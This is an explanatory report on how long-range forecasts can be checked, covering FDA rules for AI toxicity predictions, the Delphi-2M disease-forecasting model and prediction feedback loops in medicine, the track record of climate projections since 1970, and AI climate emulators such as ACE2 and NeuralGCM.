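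Alternatives to animal testing are least developed for the slow harms that are hardest to detect later. The FDA reports that validated methods exist for skin allergies and for impurities that damage DNA, but not for chronic toxicity or harm to a developing fetus. There is therefore no validated way to use an AI model to rule out another drug like DES.

### Does anyone have to check the predictions?

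Neither policy requires companies to store an AI's safety predictions and compare them with the harms that patients later suffer.

The January 2025 draft comes closest when it recommends monitoring a model's performance for as long as the company uses it and reporting some changes to the FDA. But its detailed advice on maintaining models is about manufacturing, where a model makes new predictions every day and staff can check them quickly. A company might use a safety model only once, to support an application. None of the draft's seven steps involves revisiting that prediction 10 years later. The company must document how it tested the model, but in some cases it can keep the report and show it to the FDA only on request.

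In January 2026, the FDA and its European counterpart, the EMA, published *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*, which calls for "scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation" of AI tools. Regulators could interpret this to include checking old predictions against new harms, but the principles don't mention such checks and are not binding.

The FDA's animal-testing roadmap goes further, saying that studies "should" compare the new methods' predictions with the results of human trials and with harms found after approval. If a method misses a harm, the agency should find out why and improve the method. The agency also plans to track, "to the extent feasible", how often new toxicities first appear in people or only after a drug is on the market. These are the agency's intentions and place no duties on companies. The roadmap promises close monitoring of the first drugs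 to skip an animal study, but only during clinical trials, which would end long before a 15-year harm appeared.

The FDA's progress report contains no results from comparing predictions with human outcomes. Such comparisons are not among the eight goals it rates, and the tracking system the agency plans to build next would measure changes in animal use. One year is too soon to have evidence about late harms, but predictions could already be kept for later comparison.

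The FDA could do this without inventing a new kind of study. It can already order safety studies after approval, although Hilzenrath found that many of them run late. When an AI prediction replaces an animal test, the agency could require the company to file the prediction, its stated probability and a copy of the model, and to name the registry or health records that will be used to check the prediction.

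Some predictions would still take many patients and many years to test. Suppose a certain cancer occurs only in people who take the drug, and a model predicts that fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients will develop it within 15 years. By the rule of three, the company would need to follow about 3,000 patients for the full 15 years and find no cases. If it lost 5% of them each year, it would have to enrol about 6,500 at the start.

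## An AI model that forecasts disease twenty years ahead

Although nobody has 15 years of records on a new drug, health services have decades of records on ordinary illness. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on such records that estimates a person's risk of more than 1,000 diseases and simulates up to 20 years of future health. It predicts disease rates in large groups well, but its forecasts for one person are much less certain. If doctors act on its warnings, those forecasts will also become harder to check.

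### A medical history as a sequence

Delphi-2M is a modified version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. GPT-2 processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Delphi-2M does the same with a person's diagnoses, such as asthma at 12, high blood pressure at 51 and type 2 diabetes at 58. It covers death and 1,256 diagnoses from ICD-10, an international system of disease codes. It also uses information on sex, weight, smoking and drinking, but doesn't predict them.

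In a medical history, unlike in a sentence, the time between events matters as well as their order. The researchers therefore replaced each token's position in the sequence with the person's age in days. They also trained the model to predict both the next event and when it will happen.

To do this, the model gives each possible event i a rate, λᵢ. If the rates stay constant, the chance that event j comes first is

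P(j) = λⱼ / Σλᵢ

and the average wait for the next event, whatever it is, is 1/Σλᵢ. Suppose a man's yearly rates are 0.01 for a heart attack, 0.03 for diabetes and 0.06 for everything else. They add up to 0.10, so his next event is 10 years away on average, and there is a 10% chance that it will be a heart attack. To simulate his future, a computer draws an event and a date at random using these rates, adds them to his history, recalculates the rates and repeats.

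Real rates change with age, even in people who stay healthy. The researchers therefore inserted "no event" tokens into the histories, one every five years on average, so that the model would update its rates during long gaps between diagnoses.

### How accurate it is

The researchers trained the model on records through June 2020 from 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They set aside the records of another 100,639 participants for validation.

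The main measure of the model's accuracy was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a person who developed a disease than to someone of the same sex and a similar age who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't measure calibration, since halving every predicted risk would leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged.

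| Test | When the predicted diagnoses occurred | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld UK participants, next diagnosis | Up to June 2020 | 0.76 |
| The same, ignoring the 10 years before the diagnosis | Up to June 2020 | 0.70 |
| UK participants, later records | July 2021 to July 2022 | 0.69 |
| 1.93 million Danes | 2017 | 0.67 |

The first figure overstates the model's ability to forecast, because one diagnosis often follows another within weeks as doctors investigate the same illness. *Evaluation of trajectory analysis for disease risk assessment*, a review of similar models, also found that performance fell when researchers excluded the records just before a diagnosis. The 0.70 figure is more relevant to long-range forecasting.

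Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as accurately as the risk scores doctors already use, and it predicted death more accurately than existing scores. For diabetes, it did worse than a single blood marker, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months. According to CORDIS's *What comes next for your health and when*, the model is also less reliable for mental health disorders and pregnancy.

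### Groups and individuals

The researchers also gave the model records up to age 60 for about 63,600 withheld participants and simulated one future for each. Across the whole group, the simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones. The simulations also reproduced differences between smokers and non-smokers, and between heavier and lighter people.

The simulations were much less successful at predicting which person would get which disease. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12–13% for predictions based only on age and sex. After 20 years, fewer than 14% were correct. By then, using a person's medical history improved accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

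A model can estimate risks correctly and still have a low match rate. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of a disease, and a model estimates this risk exactly. It simulates the disease in about 100 people, and about 100 people get it, but only about 10 are in both groups. The model gets the total right even though about 90% of the people it simulates as getting the disease never do. A model could do better only if it had information that distinguished these people from one another.

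A health service planning hospital beds needs only the total number of cases, but individual risks can help a doctor decide whom to treat or screen, even when nobody can tell who will fall ill. In Helmholtz's *AI predicts disease risk*, Moritz Gerstung, one of the model's developers, says that the model's estimates of the yearly risk of a heart attack for men aged 60 to 65 ranged from 4 to 100 in 10,000. Doctors would expect one heart attack a year among 2,500 men at the lowest risk or 100 men at the highest, so even most of the men at the highest risk would not have one that year.

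### How far ahead the tests really looked

Only the test on later records checked Delphi-2M's forecasts against diagnoses made after its training data ended. It covered July 2020 to July 2022, but the researchers discarded the first year to leave a gap between prediction and outcome. The evidence that Delphi-2M can predict events after its training period therefore comes from one year of diagnoses.

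The 10-year and 20-year results are backtests on people who were not in the training data but lived through the same period as those who were. Suppose the model uses a woman's records up to 2008 to predict a heart attack in 2018. It was not trained on her records, but it learned from those of 400,000 other people up to 2020, including how often heart attacks occurred in the 2010s and how well doctors prevented them, which a forecaster in 2008 could not have known.

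The Danish test has the same limitation, since it used a model trained on British records up to 2020 to predict diagnoses in 2017. The test is good evidence that the patterns hold in another country, especially as the researchers did not retrain the model. But it can't show that they will hold in 2045.

The 20-year comparison also left out people who died early. UK Biobank began recruiting in 2006, so anyone who turned 80 before July 2020 was at least 65 when they joined. The comparison therefore could not include anyone who died between 60 and 65.

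### Volunteers, treatments and codes

*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 5.5% of the people UK Biobank invited agreed to take part. Participants smoked less than other Britons and had lower rates of cancer and death. Because nearly all of them joined between the ages of 40 and 70, the data contain no deaths at younger ages, and Gerstung says the model therefore treated dying before 40 as practically impossible. Shmatko and colleagues also consider the model unreliable after age 80, because they had too few records of people that old.

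Gaps in the records also affected the predictions. Some participants had no hospital data, so diseases that only hospitals record were missing from their histories. For people with other hospital records, the model predicted these diseases at ten times the rate it did for everyone else. Shmatko and colleagues think some of the difference reflects how UK Biobank collected its data, although people who have been in hospital are also often sicker.

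Changes in treatment are a bigger problem for long forecasts. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a model that ignores treatment relies on doctors continuing to treat patients as they did in the past. They describe an older model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death. Those patients had survived because hospitals treated them intensively, so sending them home because of the low prediction could have killed them. Delphi-2M's inputs don't include prescriptions. It may give someone a low risk of a heart attack because similar people later took statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, and it can't estimate the risk without them. If a better drug arrives in 2030, Delphi-2M's heart attack forecasts for the 2040s will be too high.

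Doctors may also be using different disease codes by then. To test the model in Denmark, the researchers had to convert older diagnoses from ICD-8, an earlier edition of the codes, and remove codes that did not appear in the UK data. The World Health Organization's latest edition, ICD-11, came into effect in 2022. Anyone who checks a 20-year forecast will need rules for translating the codes. If doctors have since split a disease in two or begun to diagnose it earlier, it could seem to have become rarer or more common even if nothing else has changed.

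### Warnings that change the outcome

Suppose a model correctly gives a man an 80% chance of a heart attack within 10 years. His doctor prescribes statins and treats his blood pressure, and he never has a heart attack. The forecast's Brier score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. A forecast of 10% would have scored 0.01, but his doctor might then have left him untreated. The 80% forecast is a *self-defeating prediction*, meaning one that people act on in ways that prevent the predicted outcome.

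The same thing can happen to calibration. If 1,000 people each have a 20% risk and treatment halves it, about 100 will have heart attacks instead of 200, and the model will seem to have predicted twice the true risk. If its developers then retrain it on these patients, the new version will predict a risk of about 10% for people like them. Doctors who trust it may stop treating such people, and the number of heart attacks would then rise back to about 200 per 1,000.

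A *self-fulfilling prediction* helps bring about the outcome it forecasts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail. A model estimates that a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant has a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves ECMO for patients with at least 10%. The patient doesn't receive ECMO and dies. After more such deaths, the developers retrain the model, and it now gives these patients a zero chance of survival, even if ECMO has improved enough to save some of them.

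Ordinary accuracy checks can miss this kind of harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so withholding it makes patients with those tumours die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and raises the model's AUC. The paper also proves, for a simplified case, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it has not changed patients' outcomes.

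To find out whether a model helps, hospitals need to compare what happens to patients with and without it. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning some hospitals to use the model and others not to. Such trials can take years, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

### Withholding forecasts or recording treatment

A *hold-out set* is a group of patients whose doctors never see the model's forecasts. These patients can still have any treatment, but the forecasts can't influence it. If the health service chooses them at random, their outcomes show whether the forecasts are right under ordinary care, and developers can safely use their records to retrain the model. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, warn that it isn't enough to use patients who received a forecast but no treatment. Doctors may have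 had good reasons not to treat them, so they may differ from treated patients.

Some patients in the hold-out set may become ill when a warning could have led to earlier treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that not having such a group can still be unethical, because an inaccurate update would harm everyone else. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the total harm from a well-chosen hold-out set need grow only in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the size of the population. A population eight times as large would have about four times the total harm, or half as much per person.

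In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) think that whether a model's predictions may be withheld from some patients depends on what the model predicts. They consider withholding easier to justify for a Scottish model of the risk of emergency hospital admission within a year, since the harm is likely to be small and not immediate. They reject it, even with patients' consent, for a model that warns of sepsis, where treatment within minutes may save a life. Asking for volunteers to go without predictions would respect patients' choices but could produce an unrepresentative group, as happened with UK Biobank. Choosing whole regions at random would treat people in the same region alike but make care depend on where people live.

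Most of Delphi-2M's predictions are less urgent than a sepsis alarm, but testing its 20-year forecasts in this way would mean withholding them from some patients for 20 years. That would be hard to defend once doctors knew the warnings saved lives.

Another option is to give everyone their forecast and record what doctors do about it, including when each treatment starts and stops. Suppose 1,000 patients have a predicted risk of 20%, and doctors treat 800 of them. If 40 of the 200 untreated patients fall ill, that supports the forecast, but confounding can distort the result, as it can in studies of drug harms. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a New Zealand model that gave a woman an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease if she took blood pressure drugs and 8% if she didn't. This is most likely because people who take the drugs have had worse blood pressure in the past.

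If health services record decisions, they don't have to withhold warnings, but they do have to collect much more personal information. Chislett and colleagues say that most British healthcare settings lack the systems to do this, and that doctors often can't say how far a score influenced a decision. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that developers should give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, but they would first need to know which outcomes those were.

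### Progress toward clinical use

Before doctors start using a model, its developers can store its forecasts without showing them to anyone and later compare them with what happened. *Saga* (2026), which describes a newer model of patients' futures, proposes this "silent prospective evaluation" as the first step toward clinical use. Patients would still receive their usual care, but the researchers would have to decide in advance what to do if the model predicted a high risk of a treatable cancer.

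Doctors do not appear to be using Delphi-2M yet. Gerstung told Helmholtz that the model first needs studies that follow patients into the future and, ideally, training on data from the country that will use it. *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026) says that the clinical relevance of such models is still unclear, and that researchers rarely test whether the models can predict outcomes such as staying alive without accumulating more diseases. Developers are also working on alternatives. In August, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics to Predict Risk* (2026) reported on a model that combines health records with genetics.

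*Engineering FAIR Privacy-preserving Applications that Learn Histories of Disease* (2026) describes a version of Delphi-2M's public code that runs on a user's own device, which would protect privacy because people wouldn't have to send their medical history to a server. But unless they chose to share the results, nobody checking the forecasts later would know who had received a warning or changed their treatment because of it.

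## Climate projections checked against what happened

Climate scientists have published projections of global temperature since 1970, and many of them can now be checked, unlike Delphi-2M's forecasts for the 2040s. Most were close to what happened, though a few were right only because two mistakes cancelled out. Projections for 2050 and 2090 can't be checked yet, and researchers disagree about how far the past record can narrow them.

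### What a projection assumes

A climate projection combines a model of how the climate responds to greenhouse gases with an assumption about how much people will emit. It predicts how much the world will warm if emissions follow that path. A reader commenting on *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), a blog post by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, compared this to a doctor who tells patients their cancer risk if they smoke no cigarettes, one pack a day or two packs a day. A patient who then smokes a pack and a half a day has not proved the doctor wrong, and the fair test is whether the risk rises with smoking as the doctor said it would.

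Emissions change the temperature through *forcing*, a change in the balance between the energy Earth absorbs from the sun and the heat it loses to space. Scientists measure it in watts per square metre (W/m²). Greenhouse gases cause positive forcing because they trap heat, while sulphate particles from burning coal and oil cause negative forcing because they reflect sunlight. A projection can fail because the model responds too strongly or too weakly to a given forcing, or because the actual forcing differs from the forcing used in the projection.

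### Seventeen projections from 1970 to 2001

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, separated these two kinds of error. They found 14 projections in 11 early papers and added the main ones from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They compared each projection with observed temperatures from its publication to 2017 or its final year, whichever came first. They left the IPCC's 2007 report out of the main analysis because ten years was too short to separate the warming trend from natural ups and downs.

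The researchers counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69. Predicting no change was reasonable in the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, though it is an easy forecast to beat today.

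The second comparison removed errors in the assumed forcing. It used the transient climate response (TCR), which is how much the world has warmed by the time carbon dioxide doubles, if the concentration rises by 1% a year. That takes about 70 years. The researchers estimated an implied TCR for each projection and for the real world:

TCR_implied = F₂ₓ × ΔT/ΔF

ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, about 3.7 W/m². If a model projects 0.6°C of warming while forcing rises by 1.2 W/m², its implied TCR is 3.7 × 0.6/1.2, or 1.85°C. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched the observations.

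### Hansen's three scenarios

The best-known projections in the study come from a 1988 paper by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA, which featured in testimony to Congress that year. They ran one model with three assumptions about emissions. Scenario A assumed fast growth, Scenario C assumed drastic cuts, and Scenario B, which they called "perhaps the most plausible", was in between.

| Scenario | Assumed forcing | Skill on temperature | Skill on implied TCR |
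|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rose 97% faster than the real forcing | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | Rose 27% faster | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Roughly constant after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Scenario B projected 54% more warming than occurred. A little more than half of the overshoot came from its assumed forcing, which rose 27% too fast. The excess forcing was mainly from methane and halocarbons, a group that includes the refrigerant gases restricted by a 1987 treaty. The rest of the overshoot came from projecting about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21), an error within the uncertainty of the observations.

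Scenario C had the opposite result, scoring better on temperature than on implied TCR. Because oceans take decades to warm, the simulated world kept warming after its forcing levelled off. Dividing that warming by a very small rise in forcing makes the model look far too sensitive. The same model did well in Scenarios A and B, so the problem is the formula, which works only when forcing rises fairly steadily.

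Correcting for forcing is the right way to judge a model's physics, but people who act on a projection are affected by errors in both the physics and the assumed forcing. A city that had planned for Scenario B would have prepared for 54% more warming than occurred by 2017. In a comment under Schmidt's post, the policy researcher Roger Pielke Jr. agreed that nobody should fault Hansen for failing to predict emissions, but he still considered the forecasts too hot.

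### Two errors that cancelled

J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 on temperature, one of the best scores in the study, but only 0.41 on implied TCR. Schmidt explains that Mitchell's model was too sensitive and its forcing was too low. Several other models from the 1970s had a milder form of the same problem. They were too sensitive because they assumed that the air warms immediately in response to forcing, with no delay from the oceans, and their forcing was too low because they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide.

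Suppose the real forcing is 1.5 times the forcing from carbon dioxide alone. A model that counts only carbon dioxide but is 1.5 times too sensitive will project the right temperature. If countries then cut methane and the other gases until only carbon dioxide matters, the same model will project 50% too much warming, and checking its earlier temperature projections would not have revealed the problem.

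The least successful model, published by Rasool and Schneider in 1971, projected far too little warming. Schneider identified the missing physics in 1975, and his revised calculation with Thompson in 1981 matched the later observations much better. They could find and fix the error without waiting decades for the outcome because the model's assumptions were open to inspection.

### How much the old projections prove

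The 17 projections amount to fewer than 17 independent tests. Five came from two papers by Hansen's group. Five of the early models also used similar estimates of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause: two used 2.3°C and three used 2.4°C. If those estimates had been badly wrong, the projections from these five models would probably all have failed.

The study also tested only the average temperature of the planet's surface, so it provides no evidence on how well models project the regional conditions that a farmer or a dam builder needs to know about. A model can get the average right and still be wrong about where the warming occurs. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, note that models have simulated a warming pattern like that of El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, while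 the eastern Pacific near the equator has cooled.

Even so, these results are stronger evidence than a backtest, because nobody in 1975 could have tuned a model to temperatures from 2005. Modellers have to tune the parts of a model that represent processes too small to simulate directly, and Hausfather and colleagues note that backtests are not always independent of this tuning. The same concern applies to AI climate models trained on past weather.

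The economist Ross McKitrick thinks, mainly for statistical reasons, that the study can't support its conclusion about the models. In his tests, temperatures varied around a steady trend, while forcing drifted in a way that can make an ordinary regression look much more precise than it is. When he used year-to-year changes instead, the models he examined still didn't differ significantly from the observations, but the range for the observed TCR was so wide that it included zero. He concluded that the records were too short to tell whether the models had the right sensitivity.

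He also adjusted observed temperatures for El Niños and for the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the planet early in the period. The adjustment lowered the warming trend for 1988 to 2017 from 0.20 to 0.15°C per decade. Scenario B's trend of 0.28°C was then significantly too high, and only Scenario C matched the adjusted trend.

Hausfather and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their paper gives a physical reason to expect a roughly linear relationship between temperature and forcing as long as forcing changes slowly, so the link doesn't rest on the regression alone. But McKitrick is right that a match means little if the uncertainty is wide enough for almost any model to pass. More years of data help. In January 2026, RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, which Schmidt and other climate scientists update each year, put the observed trend since 1984 at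 0.23°C per decade. Scenarios A, B and C projected 0.35, 0.29 and 0.15°C. The observations are now slightly closer to B than to C, although unlike McKitrick's, these figures still include the effects of El Niños.

### The record heat of 2023 to 2026

In November 2026, the world was 2.05°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average. No earlier month had reached 2°C in the ERA5 dataset, which begins in 1940, according to *The first month above 2C* (Hausfather, 2026). An El Niño that may be the strongest ever measured raised the temperature about 0.6°C above the long-term trend. That trend has reached almost 1.5°C, and Hausfather estimates that it is rising by 0.34°C per decade, about twice the rate from 1970 to 2000.

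Whether this warming is faster than models projected depends on the models and the period. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, a December 2025 article by Hausfather, compares three generations of models from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research groups around the world run the same scenarios. The models from about 2004 match the warming since 1970 almost exactly but show too little warming since the early 2000s. Those from about 2011 have a similar problem. The newest generation, CMIP6, shows warming about 25% too fast since 1970 but matches the past two decades well.

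Hausfather thinks it is too early to tell whether the newest models were right, because the 15-year trend of about 0.4°C per decade began with a cool La Niña year and ended soon after a warm El Niño. Short records have misled people before. From 1998 to 2012 the world seemed to warm more slowly than models projected, but natural variation and measurement problems explained much of the gap, which later largely disappeared. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* estimates that human activity was warming the world by about 0.27°C per decade from 2016 to 2025. Carbon Brief's *State of the climate* found that temperatures in 2025, between the two recent El Niños, were nearly identical to the IPCC's central projection.

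Hansen's group has tried to use the next temperature record as a test. In February, Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026), in *Another El Nino Already?*, suggested that even a moderately strong El Niño could make 2026 the warmest year on record, mainly because the climate is highly sensitive to forcing. In June, *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year* added that such forecasts are most useful when their physical basis is clear. By early December, 2026 was level with 2024, the current record year. But the El Niño has been exceptional, not moderate, so a record would support the group's forecast much more strongly than its explanation.

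### Using today's climate to narrow the range

Scientists can't wait until 2090 to find out which models are right, so they look for a proxy. An *emergent constraint* is a relationship, found across many models, between something scientists can measure now and something they want to predict. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, used it to estimate the TCR. They took 31 CMIP6 models and plotted each one's TCR against its simulated warming since 1975. Models that had warmed more tended to have a higher TCR, so the researchers fitted a line:

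TCR = s·ΔT + η

Here ΔT is the warming since 1975, s is the slope and η is the intercept, which allows for systematic errors. On physical grounds, s should be the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide divided by the forcing so far. Putting the observed warming into this equation gave a TCR of 1.81°C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33°C. Leaving out the years 2020 to 2024 would have lowered the estimate only slightly, to 1.76°C.

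The range is still wide because the models are scattered around the line. One Norwegian model and one French model simulated almost the same warming, 0.83 and 0.84°C, but their TCRs are 1.33 and 2.48°C. The width of the range comes mostly from this scatter, so more accurate temperature measurements would do little to narrow it.

The same method gives estimates of future warming. Boardman and colleagues set theirs beside the IPCC's figures from before and after it took observations and other evidence into account. The table shows warming around 2090 relative to 1850–1900, with 90% ranges in brackets:

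| Emissions | IPCC, models alone | IPCC, constrained | Boardman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.0°C (1.3–2.8) | 1.8°C (1.3–2.4) | 1.7°C (1.1–2.3) |
| Intermediate | 2.9°C (2.1–4.0) | 2.7°C (2.1–3.5) | 2.7°C (1.8–3.5) |
| Very high | 4.8°C (3.6–6.5) | 4.4°C (3.3–5.7) | 4.2°C (3.0–5.5) |

The constraints mostly remove the hottest outcomes. They don't address the choice of emissions, which makes the largest difference in the table.

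Gyuleva and colleagues used a similar method but put the TCR between 1.9 and 2.6°C, entirely above Boardman and colleagues' central estimate. The disagreement is largely about cooling in the eastern Pacific, which has held down global temperatures in recent decades. If that cooling was a natural fluctuation, past warming makes the climate look less sensitive than it is. Gyuleva and colleagues used a statistical model to remove this effect. Liang, Gillett and Monahan, in *Accounting for Pacific climate variability increases projected global warming*, had also found that removing it raised the projections.

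Gyuleva and colleagues then used a second proxy, satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere since 2001, which also pointed to a higher TCR. CICERO's *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* describes an earlier comparison of such measurements with 37 models, in which the least sensitive models matched less well. This evidence makes the higher range harder to dismiss, but the satellite record covers only 24 years, and an error about the Pacific shared by all the models could undermine either estimate.

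Emergent constraints can also fail in newer climate models. Work cited in *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (2026) found that a constraint based on natural variations in global temperature worked for the previous generation of models but not for CMIP6. Similarly, tumour regrowth predicted survival in colorectal cancer less well once treatments changed. Projections also depend on which thermometer records modellers use. *Reduced Complexity Model Intercomparison Project Phase 2* found noticeably warmer projections when modellers used a newer version of one temperature dataset, and warned that constraints could make scientists overconfident.

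### Models that run too hot

A simple average of several climate models' projections works well only if the models are about equally good and reasonably independent. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) reports that researchers still commonly treat every model as equally plausible, despite growing evidence that this is not the best approach. The problem became obvious in CMIP6, where a group of very sensitive models pulled up the average projected warming.

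The IPCC responded in its 2021 report by combining the models with other evidence instead of relying on their average. Hausfather and colleagues later proposed the simpler fix of using only models with a TCR between 1.4 and 2.2°C, the range the IPCC considered likely. These models match the warming since 1970 well, partly because past warming helped set the range used to select them. If Gyuleva and colleagues are right, the filter excludes some models that could be correct.

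Researchers can weight models differently instead of excluding some. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) gives more weight to models that match observations better. Gyuleva and colleagues gave each family of related models equal weight, so that a research centre with four versions of one model didn't get four times the weight, but this made little difference to their results.

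Weighting climate models by past performance can still favour models whose errors cancel. Boardman and colleagues explain that a model that is highly sensitive to carbon dioxide, and in which sulphate particles cool the planet strongly, can produce the same past warming as a less sensitive model with weaker cooling. The two models' projections diverge as countries clean up their air and the particles disappear.

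### Confidence and likelihood

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines two scales that IPCC authors use to describe how sure they are. Likelihood is a probability, with "very likely" meaning at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "unlikely" no more than 33%. Confidence, which is not a probability, runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees.

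The distinction would help the road agency with its bridge paint. An AI system that gives the coating a 90% chance of lasting 50 years has stated only a likelihood. The agency would treat that figure very differently if it came from a single weathering test than if it came from decades of experience with similar paints. Under the IPCC's rules, authors should state a probability only when they have high confidence in it. If they know too little, they should describe the evidence instead, and they must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

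The guidance also tells authors to judge a conditional finding separately from its condition. They might be very confident that high emissions would bring more than 3°C of warming while considering such emissions unlikely. The guidance suggests that authors write down their own estimates before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it.

These labels are too broad for precise scoring. If 80 of 100 "likely" findings come true, the label was accurate, but readers can't tell whether the authors believed the chance was 70% or 95%. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to give a numerical range or a full probability distribution whenever they have enough information.

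## AI climate models applied to a climate they have not seen

Unlike physical models, AI climate models are too new for any of their long-range projections to have been checked against what happened. They run roughly 100 times as fast as physical models and reproduce the recent climate well, but that doesn't show they will work in a much warmer world. In 2026, several research groups looked for evidence by testing the models on other seasons, an ancient climate and simulated futures.

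### What an emulator learns

ACE2, developed at the Allen Institute for AI, is an emulator of the atmosphere. It takes the temperature, humidity, wind and pressure around the world and predicts what they will be six hours later. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, describe this kind of model with a formula that simplifies to:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t))

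Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, Δt is the time step, and f is a neural network that predicts the change. The computer feeds each prediction back into the network to get the next one, so simulating 50 years takes about 73,000 steps. During training, the network learns to match ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical weather model.

*ACE2-NEMO* (2026), which connects ACE2 to a physical ocean model, reports that ACE2 remains stable for thousands of simulated years, but that a user must supply the sea surface temperature, the incoming sunlight and the average level of carbon dioxide. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) notes that carbon dioxide is the only human influence ACE2 takes as a separate input. ACE2 therefore can't predict what will happen as countries clean up sulphate particles.

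Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid model that solves physical equations for large-scale air movements and uses a neural network for processes too small to simulate directly, such as cloud formation.

Emulators are fast because they take longer time steps than physical models and calculate fewer quantities. The emulator ACE, for example, has eight layers of atmosphere, compared with 79 in the physical model that some versions of it copy. A new version, described in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026), simulates about 775 years a day on a single AI chip.

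A physical model starts from laws that hold in any climate, such as the conservation of energy, but its tuned settings for clouds and other small-scale processes may not suit a warmer world. A pure emulator learns nearly everything from its training data, although developers can add constraints such as conserving the total mass of air. Beucler and colleagues point out that nobody can verify physical models in an unobserved climate either.

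### Two causes that rose together

Past weather records are a poor guide to the separate effects of carbon dioxide and warmer seas, because both have risen together. Suppose that in the training data, each 1°C of ocean warming comes with one extra unit of carbon dioxide, and the land warms by 1.5°C. Three networks could fit these data equally well:

| Land warming per 1°C of ocean warming | Land warming per unit of carbon dioxide | Prediction if the ocean warms by 4°C and carbon dioxide stays the same |
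|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0°C | Land warms by 6°C |
| 0.5°C | 1.0°C | Land warms by 2°C |
| −0.5°C | 2.0°C | Land cools by 2°C |

Something like the third case happened with an earlier version of ACE. Clark and colleagues report that when researchers warmed the sea surface everywhere by the same amount, the model predicted that the land would cool. When researchers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide in another version, everything in the simulation except the ocean jumped almost immediately to the conditions of a fully warmed world, which violated conservation of energy.

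Clark and colleagues fixed both problems by changing the training data. They ran nine five-year simulations with a physical model, raising the sea temperature by 1°C a year and resetting carbon dioxide every 30 days to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value. A network trained on a mix of these and older simulations closely matched the physical model in both tests, even though it used about 25% fewer training samples than the earlier versions.

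The new training data removed much of the distribution shift, but they had to come from a physical model because nobody can randomly vary the real planet's carbon dioxide. The emulator therefore inherits that model's errors, and tests against withheld simulations from the same model can't reveal them.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models trained on past weather, nearly all on data from 1979 to 2014. The organisers did not allow carbon dioxide as an input, because a network could infer the date from its steady rise and memorise when each El Niño occurred. They gave the models observed sea temperatures up to 2024. The AI models reproduced the historical climate about as well as a physical model, but some, including a version of ACE2, underestimated the warming after 2014. NeuralGCM reproduced that warming more closely.

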